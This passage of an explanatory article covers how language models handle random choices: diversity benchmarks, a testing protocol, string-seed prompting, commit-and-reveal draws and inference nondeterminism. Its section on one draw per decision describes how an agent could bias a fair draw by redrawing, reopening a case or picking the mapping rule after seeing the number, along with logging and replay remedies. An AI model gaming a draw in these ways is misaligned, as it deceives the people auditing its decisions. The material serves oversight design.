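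Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and nobody knows how often people would choose a river. The researchers began collecting human answers, then dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Rewording the prompt, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, cut the most common idea's share from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers that the labeling model could classify, but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

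Researchers can avoid arguing over what counts as a different answer by using problems that a program can check. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced ModeBench, a set of problems with many correct solutions, such as coloring the points of a network so that linked points differ. The program checks each answer and records which solution it is. The paper's measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem differ, which is one minus the agreement rate, or 1 − Σ q², where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. Unlike a count of correct solutions, this measure doesn't rise just because a model makes fewer mistakes.

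Scores published in October 2026 measure how much models vary their answers. All seven leading models tested, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, had fewer than 1.5 effective solutions on problems with up to 355 possible solutions. On one set of coloring problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but 95.1 percent of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. On programming problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four different solutions. Combining answers from two models produced more solutions than either model did alone.

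This doesn't hurt a user who needs only one valid coloring. These scores measure a model's default behavior, so a low score doesn't prove that the model would fail if told which solutions to choose among and with what probabilities.

### A test protocol

The following procedure combines the best features of these studies. It applies to choices among a few actions.

1. Test the two abilities separately. In one set of prompts, state the odds and ask the model to act on them. In another, describe only the stakes. Use neutral names for the actions and payoffs that don't come from a famous experiment.

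2. Start a new conversation for each choice, with the same reasoning setting, temperature and tools that the model will have in use. Run the test both with and without a randomizer if the model will have one.

3. Vary the names and order of the options in a balanced way. Two names and two orders make four prompts, and Foster's three pairs of names make 12.

4. Examine each prompt before pooling. Suppose an inspector model always visits A on nine of 12 prompts and always visits B on the other three. Its pooled record is a perfect 75/25, but a violator who knows the prompts can do (9 × 1 + 3 × 3)/12 = 1.5 units of damage a week, twice the minimum. Ten replies per prompt are enough to expose a fixed choice at even odds, since a fair coin gives ten identical results only 0.2 percent of the time. At 90/10, correct draws do so 35 percent of the time, so the tester needs more replies.

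5. Compare the error with that of a perfect sampler. For an action with probability p and n draws, the average gap between the observed and true frequency is roughly 0.8√(p(1 − p)/n). At even odds, this is about 12 percentage points for 10 draws, 6 for 40 and 3.6 for 120. Across Foster's nine probabilities, it averages about 2.5 points at 120 draws and 1.3 at 480. The benchmark grows with the number of options. A perfect sampler that picks 200 numbers from 1 to 100 is on average at a total variation distance of about 0.27 from an even spread, so a tester who expected something near zero would fail it.

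6. If the model will see its earlier choices, test sequences as well. Independent draws with probability p switch between two actions at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is 50 percent at even odds and 37.5 percent at 75/25. Check how the counts vary from one sequence to the next, too, because a model that fills quotas produces nearly the same count every time.

7. If the model will face an opponent, measure exploitability with split halves, prompt by prompt, and report the confidence interval. A developer should look at its upper end, because a small test can easily miss a weakness that an opponent with thousands of observations would find.

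For free text, the tester also has to define in advance what makes two answers different, and should collect human answers to the same prompts if the model is being compared with people. A passing result applies only to the model version, settings and kinds of prompt tested. In Foster's stated-odds task, for example, turning on reasoning doubled Qwen's error.

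## Supplying random draws that can be checked afterwards

A model that passes these tests draws at the right rates over many cases, but one person may still want to know whether their own draw was honest. *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's CITP, gives the example of an airport that searches 5 percent of travelers at random. A traveler who is searched can't tell whether it was by chance or because officers targeted them, even after several searches. The chance of being searched on all three of three trips is 1 in 8,000, but if a million people each fly three times, an honest system will search about 125 of them every time.

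Publishing an agent's software isn't enough to let others check its random draws. A post on the LSE blog site explains that a reviewer can confirm that a lottery program calls for a random number but can't reproduce the winner, because the number may depend on the time of day or on mouse movements that nobody recorded. To hold an agent to account for a random choice, other people must be able to repeat the draw and get the same result.

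### Four sources of chance

An AI agent can get random draws from its token sampler, from a string of characters that it writes and then reduces to a choice, from a randomizer outside the model, or from a number computed from the user or the case.

| Source | Accuracy at stated odds | What an outsider can replay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's sampler | Usually poor | Nothing, unless the operator logs the sampler's seed and the server is reproducible | The model's habits distort the odds |
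| A string the model writes | Good in capable models | The arithmetic, but not the origin of the string | The model can pick a string that suits it |
| An external randomizer | About as good as chance allows, in Foster's tests | The whole draw, from a logged seed | Whoever runs it can choose the seed |
| A number from the case | Good, with a suitable formula | The whole draw, from the case file | People who know the formula can predict the result |

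Sampling biases differ between models. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2025) reports that in rock-paper-scissors with meaningless labels, OpenAI's o1 favored the first option, DeepSeek-V3 the middle one, and DeepSeek-R1 the first and last.

If the draw is calculated from a number in the case, such as its file number, the same case always gets the same answer, so nobody can get a new draw by asking again. But an applicant who knows the formula could time an application to get a winning file number. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this. Asecuritysite's *Can I Prove That I Have Used A Random Number Generator?* (2023) describes verifiable random functions, which produce a number and a proof that anyone can check using a public key, while the private key stays secret. Each lender or employer needs its own lottery, so each would need its own key.

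### A string as a seed

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, give the model instructions that need no outside tool:

1. Write a complex, random-looking string.
2. Use the whole string to make the choice, showing the calculation.
3. Give the chosen option as the answer.

The model does the arithmetic itself. Suppose the inspector of the two sites writes the string k7Q#. Computers store each character as a number, and these four have the codes 107, 55, 81 and 35, which add up to 278. Dividing 278 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2. If remainders of 0, 1 and 2 mean site A and 3 means site B, the inspector goes to A.

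In one of the researchers' examples, DeepSeek-R1 flipped a fair coin by writing 32 characters and adding up their character codes. Thirteen of the codes were odd, so their sum was odd and the model answered tails. For unequal probabilities, it more often used a rolling hash, which multiplies the running total by a fixed number before adding each code, so the order of the characters also affects the result. Asked for heads with probability 0.3, it reduced a string to 29 on a scale from 0 to 99 and correctly chose heads because 29 is below 30.

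Adding up the codes of many characters evens out their biases. If each code is odd with probability 0.7, a one-character string gives a 70/30 coin. The sum of three codes is odd 53 percent of the time, and the sum of ten is within 0.01 percentage points of even odds. For this method, Misaki and Akiba prove that the error shrinks exponentially as the string gets longer if the characters are independent and, for most of them, the remainder's distribution is within a total variation distance of ½ from uniform. Another of their theorems allows each character to depend on the earlier ones, provided none becomes too predictable, but the model must then reduce the string with a function picked at random from a suitable family.

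Both theorems assume the string is random. In practice, the randomness comes from the sampler, so at temperature 0 the same prompt should produce the same string. Misaki and Akiba found that a model at temperature 0 can still generate a series of complex strings if its previous strings are in its context. But an opponent with a copy of the model could generate the same series.

The researchers tested five models on several target distributions, with ten sets of 100 answers for each. The table shows the average total variation distance from two of the targets: a 30/70 coin, and a choice among nine options where one has a 36 percent chance and the others have 8 percent each.

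| Model | Coin, ordinary prompt | Coin, with string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Standard random number generator | 0.04 | – | 0.13 | – |

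A model that always answers tails gets a distance of 0.30 on the coin. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came about as close to both targets as a standard generator did.

QwQ-32B did slightly worse with the string on a fair coin, where its average distance rose from 0.05 to 0.07. Of 1,000 strings examined, 947 began with the digit 7. In 50 replies the model used only the first character. That character was a 7 in 45 of them, and the 7 led to tails 43 times. Longer strings aren't always better, because they give the model more chances to make arithmetic mistakes. On the nine-option task, DeepSeek-R1's distance fell from 0.45 with 8 characters to 0.14 with about 25, then rose to 0.26 with about 140. Some small models did worse with the string on the easier tasks.

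Misaki and Akiba also had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten bots designed to find patterns, in matches of 100 games. A win scored 1 and a loss −1. The bots saw every earlier move, but the model saw none. With the string, the model scored about zero, as a random player would. It scored lower when told to play equilibrium strategies without a string, and it lost consistently when told only to play well and vary its moves.

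The method suits a game, but its transcript is weak evidence in a dispute. Anyone can check the arithmetic in it, but no one can check whether the model wrote the string before choosing an answer. When asked for a fable, DeepSeek-R1 tried out several strings and stories in its reasoning before the final one. The researchers also warn that a reasoning model may invent the calculation unless it is told to write out the steps.

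### A draw that anyone can replay

An external randomizer makes the draw instead of the model, but its operator could still cheat. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) quotes a remedy from the computer scientist Ed Felten. Before an airport checkpoint opens, officials choose a secret random value and commit to it, as if sealing it in an envelope. At the end of the day, the public can see the value and use it to check the selections.

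A hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a file, can replace the envelope. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the code or find another file with the same code.

Suppose an AI agent picks one of four restaurants for a surprise inspection each week, with odds that depend on their past violations.

| Restaurant | Chance | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40% | 0–39 |
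| East | 30% | 40–69 |
| South | 20% | 70–89 |
| West | 10% | 90–99 |

1. On Monday morning the agency publishes this table and the rule for the draw. The rule adds a secret number to the last two digits of that evening's state lottery result and keeps the last two digits of the total.
2. The agency's software picks a secret number at random, 58, and attaches a long string of random characters. The agency publishes the hash of the whole. Without the extra characters, anyone could hash all 100 possible numbers and see which one matched.
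3. The lottery result ends in 17. The total is 75, so the inspector goes to South on Tuesday, unannounced.
4. On Wednesday the agency reveals the number 58 and the extra characters. Anyone can hash them, compare the result with Monday's hash, add 17 and look up 75 in the table.

The lottery result prevents the agency from using its secret number to choose which restaurant to inspect. If the secret number alone decided, an agency that wanted to inspect West could commit to 95. Once the lottery result is added, the restaurants' odds are the same whatever number the agency chooses, because each of the 100 possible lottery endings leads to a different total. The secret number prevents the restaurants from working out on Monday evening which of them will be inspected.

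If the draw doesn't need to surprise anyone, a public number is enough. The blog Educated Guesswork recommends first publishing an ordered list and a selection method, then using a seed that people can verify but that nobody likely to cheat can predict or control. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, selects volunteers for its nominating committee this way, using numbers such as lottery results or stock prices. A law review article, also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, applies similar tools to the US State Department's lottery for diversity visas.

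The agency can keep the number 58 secret until the inspection and disclose it afterwards, because South's owner could use it only beforehand. By Wednesday, the number won't help the owner predict next week's draw, provided that the agency picks a fresh secret each time. An agency that derived a whole year's draws from one seed couldn't reveal the seed until December without exposing the remaining draws. It could instead publish 52 separate hashes in January and reveal the secret behind one of them each week.

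The agency might also ignore a draw and then refuse to reveal its secret. Observers would notice the refusal but couldn't tell which restaurant the draw had selected. An auditor who had held a copy of the secret from the start could tell them.

### One draw per decision

An agent can bias a fair random choice by drawing again until it likes the result. If the agent wants to inspect West and can make four draws but report only one, its chance of getting West rises from 10 percent to 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). The remedy is to make the first draw binding and record every request somewhere the agent can't edit.

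Foster's experiment shows how to keep such a record. His software computed each number from a master seed, the decision's identifier and the number of the draw, so running the first draw again gives the same result. It never showed the seed to the model. It kept every draw, and an audit later replayed them all and checked that each recorded action matched the model's final reply. The models could request four draws per decision, but only Qwen3.8 and Nemotron ever requested a second, in 47 of nearly 26,000 decisions. An agent that can cancel a case and reopen it under a new identifier can also get a new draw, so the identifiers need to be outside its control too.

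The agent also has to choose the rule that turns a number into an action before the draw. Foster's models usually chose the named letter when the number was below the stated probability, but in some replies they reversed the rule and chose it when the number was at the top of the range. At even odds, Gemma did this in 201 of 480 decisions. Either rule gives the right probability if the agent chooses it before the draw. An agent that chose between them after seeing the number could justify either letter on every draw at even odds. At a stated probability of 1/4, it could choose the named letter anywhere from never to half the time. The models' overall frequencies were accurate, so there is no sign that they exploited this. An operator can prevent it by having the software return an action instead of a number.

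### Variation that nobody planned

Language models' outputs also vary for reasons unrelated to deliberate random draws. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen model, asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, gave 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City."

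The cause was the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers for each request. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

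The researchers rewrote the relevant operations to use the same order whatever the group size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. On a smaller model, the change increased the time for a test batch from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimization. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, besides group size, the number and version of the processors change a model's answers, and that in reasoning models a small early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

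Nobody can replay this variation without knowing what else the server was doing, but the draw can still be checked if the agency records the odds and the rule beforehand. An auditor can then replay the choice of restaurant with a hash and some addition, without running the model. Reproducible servers matter when the auditor wants to check how the model arrived at the odds. On such a server, even ordinary token sampling could be replayed if the operator logged the sampler's seed.

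### Reasons and numbers

South's owner may accept that the draw was honest and still object that the number 75 isn't a reason for the decision. People affected by a decision want to know what counted against them, so they can correct a mistake or do better next time.

The agency can reply by giving the owner the reasons for the probabilities. South had a 20 percent chance because it had two violations last year, and any restaurant with the same record would have had the same chance. The agency can also explain that it drew at random because it has one inspector, and if it always visited the restaurant with the worst record, the other three would have little reason to fear an inspection.

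The owner can contest these reasons. If one of the violations belonged to a previous tenant, the odds were wrong, and the replay shows whether the error changed the outcome. For example, if South's correct range had been 70–74, the number 75 would have sent the inspector elsewhere.

The reply works for surprise inspections and for scarce goods where a lottery is fair to people with similar claims. It fails when each person is owed a judgment on the merits, as in a criminal trial. A deterministic rule doesn't always give people a satisfying reason either. An applicant who narrowly misses a cutoff learns why they lost, but not why such a small difference should decide the outcome.

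Replaying the draw also shows only that the agency followed its published odds. An agency could run the draw correctly from a table of odds that treated some restaurants worse because of their owners' nationality, so the table needs the same scrutiny as any other decision about those restaurants.
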